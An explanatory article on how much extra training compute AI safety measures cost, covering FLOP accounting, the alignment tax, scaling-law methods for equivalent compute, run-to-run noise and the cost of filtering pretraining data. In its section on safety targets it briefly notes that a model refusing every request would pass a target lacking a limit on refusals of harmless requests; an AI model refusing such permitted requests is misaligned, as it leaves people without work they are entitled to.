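# The training compute cost of AI safety measures

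## What training compute is and how safety measures use it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, training compute is a rough measure of cost and a less reliable measure of ability. The European Union's AI Act also uses it, presuming a general-purpose model to be high-impact once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOPs (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

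Many measures that make a model safer use extra training compute. A developer may train on additional data, run a second model to grade the first one's work, or accept a design that improves less with each operation. The baseline is the model the developer would have trained without the measure, and the overhead is the extra training compute the safer model needs to match the baseline's performance. With an overhead of 10%, a run of 10²⁵ FLOPs becomes one of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

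### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model goes through a vast body of text and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how far off these predictions are. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. After each batch of text, the training software calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, then adjusts the parameters to lower it.

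Fine-tuning repeats this procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. Many developers follow it with preference training, which uses pairs of answers and makes the better answer in each pair more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts at a task, called rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

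Each training stage's share of total compute varies widely between models. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the stages for Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The shared base of the 32-billion-parameter version took about 1.12 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor). Turning this base into a reasoning model took about 97,000 more, while turning it into an instruction-following model took only 7,000. The stages specific to the reasoning model therefore made up about 8% of its GPU-hours, and a safety measure that doubled them would have added 8% to the total. The newsletter post *Model Drop* (2026) reports a much higher share for Composer 2.5, a coding model that the company Cursor built on another developer's open model, with 85% of the compute going into Cursor's own RL and post-training.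 If that is right, doubling those stages would add 85% to the total. An overhead reported for one stage therefore can't be converted into an overhead on total compute without that stage's share.

### Why training takes six operations per parameter per token

Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To run a model over one token, a computation called a forward pass, the hardware uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2N operations. Training adds a backward pass, which computes two sets of derivatives. One set relates the loss to the inputs of each layer, and the software needs it to carry the calculation back to the layer before. The other relates the loss to the parameters themselves and supplies the update. Each set takes a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one, as the appendix to *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper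 on models of satellite data, sets out for a single layer. That makes 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 operations per parameter per token, and for the whole run

C ≈ 6ND.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimated compute this way, and the rule has since become the common convention. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend it for dense models. In one of their examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹², or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs. Running the finished model over the same text would take a third as much compute.

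Reinforcement learning uses more compute per token because the model must first generate the text it learns from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, count 2N for generating each rollout token and 6N for the update, for a total of 8N. Many recipes also run a reference model, a frozen earlier copy, and penalise the trained model for drifting from it. This adds another forward pass, which raises the total to 10N.

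| Activity | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Running a model | 2N |
| Pretraining or supervised fine-tuning | 6N |
| Preference training with a reference model | 8N |
| RL without a reference model | 8N per rollout token |
| RL with a reference model | 10N per rollout token |
| Scoring text with an auxiliary model of M parameters | 2M |

Erben and colleagues point out that a frozen network parameter still requires four operations per token during training, because freezing it eliminates only the computation of its update.

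Two of the rule's weak spots matter for safety work, and the first is the definition of N. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, while the later "Chinchilla" study counted all parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference, which matters little for large models but can be significant for small ones. With Kaplan's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a model with 12 layers and width 768 has 85 million parameters without the token embeddings and 124 million with them, so two compute estimates for the same small experiment can differ by 45% for this reason alone. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, N must be the number of parameters active for each token.

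The 2N count's other weakness is that it underestimates compute for long text. It omits part of attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, and that part grows with the length of the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, ignored it because it typically came to less than 10% of the total. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of omitted to counted compute is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width. For a width of 8,000 and a context of 1,000 tokens, this is about 1%. But rollouts in current agent training can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026). At 200,000 tokens, the omitted compute for the same model with standard attention would be about twice the counted compute. Forms of attention that need less compute reduce this ratio. A measure that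 lengthens rollouts may therefore use far more compute than a 2N estimate would show.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of processors by running time, peak speed and average utilisation. Erben and colleagues report that the hardware and formula estimates differ by a factor of about 1.4 across 23 models that have both, with a wide spread. That difference would hide an overhead of 5% if one run's figure came from the hardware and the other's from the formula, so both runs need the same method.

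### The safety tax

The overhead is part of the safety tax, also called the alignment tax, which is everything given up to make a system safe. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea and Paul Christiano with popularizing it. Both were early writers on AI alignment. The entry on the term at LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, includes developer time, extra compute and lost performance. In that entry, the tax ranges from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, to a maximum, where making the system safe destroys all its usefulness.

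Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, split the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay circulating by January 2023. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work, including researchers' time, compute and pay for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and aligning it well enough to release. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* draws a similar distinction between performance, cost and date.

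An estimate of training compute covers the compute within the development tax. It also covers the performance tax if the lost performance is restated as training compute. Leike restated it as extra compute at the time of use. If a model must always make two attempts and keep the better one, he puts the tax at 100%. If it needs the best of four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, he puts the tax at 40%. By the logic of the first example, the second figure should be 30%, because the baseline already includes one of the four attempts. Forgetting to subtract the baseline is an easy mistake in training estimates too.

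Counting FLOPs does not measure delay, which can be a larger concern than compute. Leike recalls that the alignment pipeline for GPT-3 took about nine months.

### Four ways a measure uses training compute

Some safety measures increase the compute used per token. For example, adding a reference model to RL raises the compute per rollout token from 8N to 10N, or 25%, without changing the number of tokens. Developers also use reference models for reasons besides safety.

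Some safety measures use more compute because they add tokens or rollouts to training. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model that learned from human feedback, it mixed pretraining text into the fine-tuning to protect the model's other abilities. Training on each added token takes 6N FLOP. Text that a model has to write first takes more, particularly if the developer discards most of it. The European Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, and it counts the compute used to generate all 100. If the generator is as large as the model in training, each token kept takes 20N FLOP to generate, over three times the 6N for training on it.

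**Auxiliary models.** Some measures need another model, which the developer must train, run or both. One example is a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained models on mathematics problems under fixed compute budgets, which they split between generating rollouts, updating the model and scoring. When simple rules scored the work of a 3-billion-parameter model, training reward was highest with about 72% of the budget in updates. When a 7-billion-parameter process reward model did the scoring, that share was about 44%. They conclude only that the scorer had used up part of the budget, not that such feedback requires less learning. Based on the table above, full RL training of a 3-billion-parameter model takes 24 billion operations per rollout token, and a 7-billion-parameter scorer adds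 14 billion, or 58%. A small scorer would add a negligible percentage if the model being trained were very large. Training the scorer takes additional compute, which a developer can spread over every model that the scorer later grades.

**Forgone efficiency** means that the developer performs no extra operations but gets a weaker model for the same compute. The first version of InstructGPT, for example, lost performance on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Counting operations doesn't reveal this loss, so one has to estimate how much compute the baseline recipe would have needed to reach the same lower performance. Developers can also trade one kind of overhead for another. OpenAI recovered most of the lost performance by adding pretraining text, which replaced forgone efficiency with extra tokens.

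### Costs that are not training compute

A filter that screens a chatbot's replies uses about 2M operations per token for as long as the service runs. This compute grows with the number of users and counts as part of serving the model. Staff time and human labels are development costs, but they aren't compute. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, and he expected most of that cost to stay the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The compute in every table entry, by contrast, scales with the size of some model.

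Tests are a borderline case of training compute. The European Commission excludes evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) because they do not improve the model's capabilities. It also excludes the compute used to train reward models. That is reasonable for a legal threshold meant to track capability, but a developer measuring how much compute a safety measure uses should count the reward model.

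Counting only the final training run leaves out several items, the largest of which is experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. At those shares, a safety measure that added 10% to the final run's compute would add only 1–2% to research compute spending if it needed no experiments of its own, but it probably would need them. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues found that trial runs and failed runs took more than 91% of the GPU-hours in every post-training stage, over ten times what the final runs took.

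### Negative overheads

Some safety measures also make a model more useful, so their overhead can be negative. Leike notes that alignment fine-tuning has sometimes raised benchmark scores. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Taken literally, this implies an enormous saving in compute, but the result concerns which answers people prefer and is weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning. Leike adds that it doesn't account for content restrictions, which may add overhead of their own. The comparison is also dated, because every large developer now trains its chatbots to follow instructions whether or not safety is the aim. This training is now part of the baseline, so its gains can't be counted as savings from a new safety measure.

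## Measuring the extra compute against a baseline

Researchers usually measure a safer model's compute overhead by estimating how much compute the baseline recipe would have needed to perform as well. They compare this estimate, called the safer model's equivalent compute, with the compute the safer model actually used. If the safer model used 10²⁴ FLOPs and the baseline recipe would have needed 8 × 10²³, the overhead is 25%. Subtracting the baseline model's FLOP count from the safer model's does not give the overhead, because the two models rarely perform equally well.

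### From loss to equivalent compute

The conversion relies on a scaling law, an empirical formula for how performance improves with compute. Over a wide range, a language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its training compute:

L = a × C^(−b)

Here b is the scaling exponent. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the formula is a straight line with slope −b. Researchers find a and b by fitting the line to finished models, because they can't derive the values in advance. The values hold only for the training recipe, data mix and test texts used in the fit.

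Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, went through the whole procedure for a method that confines a model's biology knowledge to a removable part. They trained baselines with 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, with the number of tokens in proportion to model size, and fitted the power law to their losses on held-out articles. Then they trained a 254-million-parameter model with the safety method, measured its loss on the same articles, and solved the fitted formula for the compute at which a baseline would have that loss:

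C_eq = (a / L)^(1/b)

If the safer run took compute C, the overhead is C / C_eq − 1. Shilov and colleagues instead report a "compute penalty", which is 1 − C_eq / C. The two measures are close when small, since a 5% penalty is a 5.3% overhead, but the gap widens as they grow. A 38% penalty is a 61% overhead, and a 99% penalty means the safer recipe needs a hundred times the compute.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, interpolated between neighbouring baselines on the logarithmic plot instead of fitting a single line. This works even if the trend is curved, but an error in one baseline directly affects the estimate of extra compute.

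Both versions involve finding a baseline as good as the safer model, whereas a developer usually wants to know how much compute the safer model needs to match the baseline. The two answers agree if the recipes' lines are parallel on the logarithmic plot. If the lines converge or diverge, the overhead depends on the compute at which it is measured, and an overhead figure is incomplete without that information. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the efficiency gain from a new algorithm, which is the inverse of an overhead, as a function of compute. It compares transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older kind of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

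### Equal-compute sweeps

A baseline model has to perform well for its compute budget. Under the rule C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget C can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. With 10²⁰ FLOPs, a 250-million-parameter model can train on 67 billion tokens and a 4-billion-parameter model on only about 4 billion. As *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) explains, a plot of loss against model size at fixed compute is U-shaped, because very small models lack capacity and very large ones see too little data.

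An equal-compute or IsoFLOP sweep finds the bottom of that U. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) trained models of several sizes at each of five budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs. For each budget, it fitted a quadratic curve to the loss against the logarithm of model size and took the minimum. It then fitted a scaling law through the five minima. These sweeps can be large. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets.

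The cleanest way to find a safety measure's overhead is to run one sweep for the baseline recipe and another for the safer one, then take the horizontal distance between the two lines of minima. Both sweeps are needed because a safety measure can change the best model size. If it reserves some parameters for a special purpose, the best size may be a little larger, and testing only at the baseline's best size will then overstate the overhead. Using a badly sized baseline understates it.

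Few research teams have enough compute to run two sweeps. A common way to save compute is to train every baseline at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, as Shilov and colleagues did. This is adequate as long as the safer model is trained at that ratio too. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) finds that such a set of models leaves the fit poorly constrained at other ratios, so these baselines are a weak guide to a safety measure that changes the ratio, for example by removing a third of the available text.

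A shortcut that takes even less compute is to compare the safer model with unfinished checkpoints from a single baseline run. This tends to underestimate the overhead, because developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each parameter update, towards the end of a run, which makes the loss drop faster. Suppose the safer model's final loss matches the baseline's at 80% of training, which implies an overhead of 25%. A baseline planned from the start for 80% of the compute would have finished with a lower loss than that checkpoint, so the true overhead is higher.

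### A worked example

A small difference in loss can correspond to a much larger percentage difference in compute. Suppose a baseline's loss falls as compute to the power −0.06, and a safer model trained with the same compute finishes with a loss 1% higher. Lowering the safer model's loss by a factor of 1.01 to match the baseline would take 1.01^(1/0.06), or about 1.18, times the compute, which is an 18% overhead.

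If the equivalent compute is 5% below the actual compute, the loss is higher by a factor of 0.95^(−0.06), or 1.003. With a baseline loss of 3.00, the safer model's loss would be 3.009.

| Rise in loss | Equivalent compute, as a share of actual | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.3% | 95% | 5% |
| 1% | 85% | 18% |
| 2% | 72% | 39% |
| 5% | 44% | 126% |

The estimate is sensitive to the exponent. With 0.05 instead of 0.06, the 1% rise is equivalent to 22% more compute, and with 0.08 it is equivalent to 13%.

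The exponent also depends on whether the fit includes a floor. No model can predict text perfectly, so many researchers subtract an estimate of the irreducible loss before fitting. Gundlach and colleagues subtract 1.9. At a loss of 3.0, that leaves a reducible loss of 1.1, so an increase of 0.03 is 1% of the total but 2.7% of the reducible part. The exponent for the reducible part is larger, about 0.16 in this example, so the overhead is still 18%. Applying the total-loss exponent of 0.06 to the 2.7% would wrongly give 57%. The floor also means that a 1% rise in loss corresponds to more extra compute as models improve, reaching about 54% at a loss of 2.2 with the same figures.

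### Small overheads and random variation

Two runs of the same recipe finish with different losses because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. For a 300-million-parameter model, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates a standard deviation of 0.008 from five runs. The 5% penalty above raised the loss by 0.009. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.012, which at these values is equivalent to roughly 6% of compute, so one run of each recipe isn't enough to distinguish a 5% overhead from zero.

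By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 16 × (standard deviation / difference)² runs of each recipe. With the numbers above, that is 13 runs. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Benchmark scores after reinforcement learning are noisier still. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that confirming a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 runs per configuration, and confirming a gain of 2 points takes about a hundred.

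Few studies repeat their training runs with different seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices). *SPICE* (2026), a paper on distributed pretraining, reports one run per configuration, notes that related studies do the same, and rounds losses to two decimal places. At a loss of 3, a difference of 0.01 corresponds to nearly 6% of compute. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) uses three seeds, but only at one small setting, because repeating every size would take too much compute. With only three runs, the 95% confidence interval around the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations each way.

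Researchers can compare two recipes more precisely for the same money by pairing runs that share a seed, which cancels part of the randomness. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) tests same-seed differences over four seeds. Pairing probably helps less with a safety measure that removes training text, because the two runs see different data.

Shilov and colleagues averaged three runs and report their method's compute penalty on general knowledge as 5% in some places and 6% in others. If their runs varied as much as those of the 300-million-parameter model, and the exponent and loss matched the worked example, the standard error would be nearly 4% of compute. This is a rough calculation with borrowed numbers, but it suggests that their result is better read as "probably under 15%" than as 5%.

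### Which loss to compare

Measures that remove knowledge have a forget domain, which the developer wants the model to lack, and a retain domain, which it should keep. Shilov and colleagues fitted a separate scaling law for each domain and found these penalties: 99% on biology, 38% on neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, and about 5% on culture, geography and history. The biology penalty is intended, so only the other two are unwanted. How much the 38% matters depends on how much the developer's customers care about medicine and chemistry.

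Rathi and Radford's most quoted number also measures success rather than overhead. Their largest filtered model was 7,000 times less compute-efficient on medicine, the domain they wanted to suppress. That figure is an extrapolation. If training compute grew with the square of model size, as it does at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, their smallest baseline took about 1/900 of the largest model's compute, so no baseline was as weak on medicine as the filtered model.

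Averaging the loss over all text mixes the two domains. If biology makes up 3.7% of the text, as in the Wikipedia experiment, and its loss rises by 30%, the average loss rises by about 1.1%. By the method in the worked example, that would look like a 20% compute overhead, even if the model does just as well on all other text.

Each domain also needs its own exponent. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) found that even the best model size for a given compute budget depends on the skill or validation text in question. In one of Held and colleagues' datasets, increasing compute from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs reduced loss on science and engineering exam questions from 2.45 to 1.56, and on humanities questions from 3.16 to a projected 1.61, which gives exponents of about 0.10 and 0.15. Offsetting a 1% rise in loss therefore takes about 11% more compute in science and engineering and 7% more in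 the humanities.

### Equal compute or equal data

Shilov and colleagues also tested plain filters that deleted biology articles before training. The penalty on general knowledge was −10% for a filter that removed only biology and −15% for one that also removed neighbouring subjects. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so other articles replaced the deleted ones, and the filtered models got more practice on the general topics in the test. The filters therefore did not make training more efficient in any useful sense.

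That is a fair comparison for a developer with more good text than it can use. A developer who has run out of text can't replace what it deletes, so it should compare recipes that start from the same pool of data. The same researchers made this kind of comparison in another experiment, on children's stories in English and Spanish. They removed the Spanish stories and trained once through the rest, so the filtered run used less compute.

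The choice of baseline also changes how methods rank. The removable-knowledge method has a compute overhead of about 5% against the unfiltered baseline, but about 16% (1.10 / 0.95) against the biology filter at equal compute. The −10% is somewhat doubtful, though. Biology was 3.7% of the tokens, so deleting it makes room for about 4% more of everything else. The rest of the gain could come from model capacity no longer used for biology, or it could be noise.

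### Loss or benchmark scores

Benchmark scores are closer than loss to what customers notice, but they measure small overheads poorly. Held and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, follows an S-shaped curve as loss falls. Near the bottom of the curve, where models are guessing, and near the top, where they get almost everything right, the score barely changes when loss does. Rathi and Radford found that their baselines below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak to give any signal on medical benchmarks. "No drop on benchmarks" from a small model is therefore weak evidence that a safety measure has no overhead.

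The format of the questions also affects how well compute predicts loss. When Held and colleagues used the traditional multiple-choice prompt, compute explained only 28% of the variation in loss on the answers. With a modified prompt, it explained 61%, and accuracy was almost the same.

A sensible compromise is to use compute to predict loss on the benchmark's answers, then use that loss to predict accuracy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used this method to forecast its largest model's scores from runs of at most 10²² FLOPs, and underestimated them only slightly. For a safety measure, one would reverse the steps, converting a drop in accuracy into a rise in loss, and that rise into compute.

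Pretraining loss can't be used to measure the overhead of a safety measure that acts during reinforcement learning, because the model is then learning to complete tasks rather than predict text. Researchers can instead bound the overhead by comparing pairs of models. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes this method for improvements added after training. It looks for a small model with the improvement that outperforms a larger model without it, where both have the same architecture and training method. To bound the overhead of a safety measure, the comparison is reversed, and the safer model is compared with baselines trained on less compute. Suppose a safer model took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, a baseline trained with 10²³ FLOPs performs at least as well, and a baseline trained with 9 × 10²² FLOPs performs worse. The overhead at that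 level of performance is then between 30% and 44%.

### What to count as compute

The C in the formula often covers only the compute for the main training run. In a small experiment, the auxiliary models this leaves out can account for most of the extra compute.

Rathi and Radford describe their filter in enough detail to estimate the compute it used. It consists of two networks of 224 million parameters each, one trained to predict text forwards and the other backwards, on about 80 tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, training the pair took about 12% as much compute as training their 1.8-billion-parameter model. Running the pair over that model's training text adds another 8%. The filter's overhead was therefore around 20%, not counting any change in loss or the compute used by the larger models that labelled examples for it. The same pair would add less than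 0.2% to a 100-billion-parameter run on 2 trillion tokens, which is clearly the more relevant figure for a large developer.

Failed and exploratory runs are harder to handle. Morrison and colleagues found that these runs used ten times as much compute as the final runs in Olmo 3's post-training. Baselines need such runs too, so a safety measure's overhead should include only the experiments that the measure itself made necessary. Papers almost never report which experiments those were. Held and colleagues also warn that inconsistent tuning of training settings can distort scaling comparisons, and researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than the baseline.

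### Holding safety fixed

A developer can reduce the compute that almost any safety measure uses by doing less of it. Halving the rounds of training against attacks roughly halves the compute they use, and a filter with a higher threshold deletes less of the useful text. An overhead therefore means little without the level of safety achieved. The comparison between Shilov and colleagues' removable-knowledge method and the biology filter doesn't hold safety constant. The filter used less compute, but its equivalent compute on biology was 5% of the baseline's, against 1% for the removable-knowledge method.

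*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) offers the most careful proposal for fixing the target. It defines the alignment burden as the amount of a resource that a method needs to bring a model from a starting point to a safety target, with the resource, method and starting point all stated. The target sets a maximum for the rate of violations, the rate of refusals on harmless requests, and the loss of capability. Without the limit on refusals, a model that refused everything would pass. The attacks used in training should also come from different families than those in the test, so that the model has to become safer and not just learn the test.

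Canale proposes three ways to measure the burden. One is to count the distinct failures that a fixed red-teaming procedure finds with a fixed budget, each of which someone then has to correct. Converting this count to compute requires an estimate of the compute each correction takes. The measure's weakness is that the fixed procedure may find a smaller share of failures in a more capable model, which would make the burden seem to fall.

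Another measure of the burden is the least safety training, in examples or compute, that meets the target by satisfying all the limits. If the model meets the target before training starts, the burden is zero. If it never does, researchers can give only a lower bound, as happened with one weak form of adversarial training in Canale's analysis. Researchers who drop such cases understate the safety training a method needs. The compute should include the search for attacks, which Canale counts.

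The last quantity is the capability lost once the model reaches the safety target, expressed as training compute. It is again calculated with the equivalent-compute method, this time holding safety fixed. Canale allows this quantity to be negative.

The overhead of a safety measure includes both the compute it uses and the compute equivalent of any capability the model loses. If safety training adds 2% to the compute of the original run, and the resulting model performs like a baseline trained with 5% less compute than that run, the overhead is 1.02 / 0.95 − 1, or about 7%. Developers can reduce one part by increasing the other, for instance by training longer to recover lost capability, so an estimate that reports only one part can be made misleadingly low.

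### Comparisons with other developers' models

Training a matched baseline is expensive, and some papers compare their finished model with other developers' models. For example, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) compares its 8-billion-parameter model with open models trained on 2–16 times more compute. It also includes matched equal-compute sweeps, which are much better evidence.

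Developers differ in data, architecture and tuning, and these differences affect training compute far more than most safety measures do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched the capability of earlier ones with less training compute. The reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold per year, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". At that median rate, a rival model two weeks older would need about 9% more compute for the same capability. A comparison between developers therefore could not detect a safety overhead of 5% or 10%, or even one of 100%.

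### A checklist for published estimates

| Sign to look for | Likely effect on the overhead |
|---|---|
| A "penalty" or "slowdown" without a formula | Unclear until converted to C / C_eq − 1 |
| Other developers' models as the baseline | Could be wrong in either direction, by a large factor |
| Unfinished checkpoints as the baseline | Too low |
| A headline figure from the forget domain, or one average over all text | Too high |
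| The same number of steps after filtering, when the developer has no spare text | Too low |
| An exponent for reducible loss applied to total loss | Too low |
| An exponent for total loss applied to reducible loss | Too high |
| Equivalent compute below that of the smallest baseline | Uncertain, because it is an extrapolation |
| One run per recipe, or losses to two decimals | Noise of several percent either way |
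| Only benchmark scores, close to guessing or to full marks | Too low |
| A search for good training settings for the safer recipe only | Too low |
| No compute listed for classifiers, reward models or attack search | Too low |
| No fixed safety target, or no figure for refusals of harmless requests | Usually too low |

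## Filtering and supplementing pretraining data

A developer who wants a model to lack some kind of knowledge can remove text containing it before pretraining. Filtering uses compute to search a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens or more, and it prevents the model from learning from any of the removed text, including harmless text. For a large model, the search takes well under 1% of training compute. The effect of the lost text is harder to estimate because it depends on how much unused text the developer has to replace it.

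A developer can also add documents in which AI systems behave well. Another model usually writes them, so they take compute to generate as well as to train on.

### How a filter works

The developer starts by defining the forget domain. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They counted clinical information, virology and neurology as medical, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) chose biology related to biological weapons and defined it using a published set of 24,453 scientific papers as examples.

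The next step is to label a sample, usually with a large language model. Rathi and Radford also labelled single tokens, using a sparse autoencoder. This tool splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to one topic. They applied it to a model with 9 billion parameters and found 600 features with medical descriptions. They counted a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, or if at least one was active and the token was next to a medical token.

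The developer then trains a much smaller classifier on these labels, because the labelling model is too large to run over the whole corpus. The classifier's F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged text that belongs to the forget domain, and recall, the share of forget-domain text that the classifier flags. Rathi and Radford's final classifier reached an F1 of 0.894. A pair of 61-million-parameter networks reached 0.880, while ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose network with 395 million parameters, reached 0.812.

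The classifier scores each document or token for risk, and the developer filters out text that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold raises recall and lowers precision. In the final stage of pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed 2.0% of documents at a threshold of 0.5 and 5.0% at a threshold of 0.0105.

A document filter deletes whole documents, while a token filter keeps the document and acts only on flagged tokens, through either loss masking or removal. Loss masking keeps those tokens as context but excludes them from the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal does the same but also replaces the tokens with a placeholder in the text. Neither method saves compute, since every position still passes through the network.

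Token filters exist because documents mix subjects. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in them were medical. Only about 23% of all documents had no medical tokens. Deleting the flagged documents therefore removes harmless text and still leaves some medical text behind.

Training on the filtered text then proceeds as usual, but the filter has to be in place from the start. When Rathi and Radford began masking 40% of the way through training, the effect on medical capability was about ten times weaker.

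### The classifier's share of training compute

Running a classifier with N_c parameters once over D tokens takes about 2N_cD operations. Training a model with N parameters on the same tokens takes 6ND. The classifier's share of training compute is therefore

2N_cD / 6ND = N_c / 3N

Running a 224-million-parameter classifier over the pretraining data takes about 4% of the compute needed to train a 1.8-billion-parameter model on that data. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the figure is 0.07%. Rathi and Radford use two networks of this size, which doubles both percentages. Filtering all the data with their 9-billion-parameter labelling model would have taken about 170% of the compute needed to train the 1.8-billion-parameter model.

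The formula assumes that the classifier processes exactly the tokens the model trains on. If it scans R raw tokens for each token the developer keeps, and the model goes through the kept text E times, the share becomes

(N_c / 3N) × (R / E)

With R = 10 and E = 1, the pair of networks would use 83% as much compute as training the smaller model and 1.5% as much as training the larger one. A developer can avoid most of this by running the safety classifier after the filters for duplicates and low-quality text, which need less compute. Training on the text twice halves the share, as does training a second model of the same size on the same filtered corpus. Many developers already run a classifier to judge text quality. If that network can also produce a safety score, the extra compute is close to zero.

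Screening documents with a keyword search before running a classifier also reduces compute. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to draw up a list of 6,178 technical terms from the papers. The search cleared every document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining corpus, and only the rest went to a fine-tuned ModernBERT-large. Running the classifier on these remaining documents took about 18% of the operations it would have needed for all the text. That is more than their share of the documents, about 8%, probably because long documents are more likely to contain two of the terms.

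Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The most expensive version of the filter used compute as follows:

| Item | FLOPs | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling web documents with the 70B model | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.14% |
| Rewriting papers as lectures, exams and articles, for variety | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.42% |
| Training the classifier | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
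| Running it over the main pretraining text | 6.9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.22% |
| Running it over the final-stage text | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Total | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.83% |

The total falls to 0.61% if the classifier screens only the final-stage text. About 70% of the compute in the table is used once and doesn't grow with the model or the corpus. The estimate for rewriting may also be too high, because the paper's method description lists an 8-billion-parameter model for that step.

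The percentages need adjusting before they are compared with other estimates, because O'Brien and colleagues measured about 8.3 operations per parameter per token in training instead of the usual 6. The difference arose mainly because their software saved memory by repeating some calculations. Relative to the usual 6ND, the overheads are 1.2% and 0.85%.

The overhead of filtering is also much larger when measured in GPU time than in operations. The filtering run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 2,900 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 GPU-hours needed to train one model. The GPUs averaged only around 1% of their peak speed, probably because the keyword search runs on CPUs and left them idle. Better engineering would remove most of this overhead, and O'Brien and colleagues used the filter for a whole family of models, which lowers the overhead per model.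 Still, a developer estimating the cost of a first attempt should budget for GPU time as well as FLOPs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high costs among the obstacles to filtering, along with errors and damage to the dataset. For a large developer, compute can't be the main reason for the high costs, and expert labels are a more likely one. O'Brien and colleagues report that the datasets and tests they relied on cost over $200,000 to make, while the compute contract for all their pretraining runs came to $476,000.

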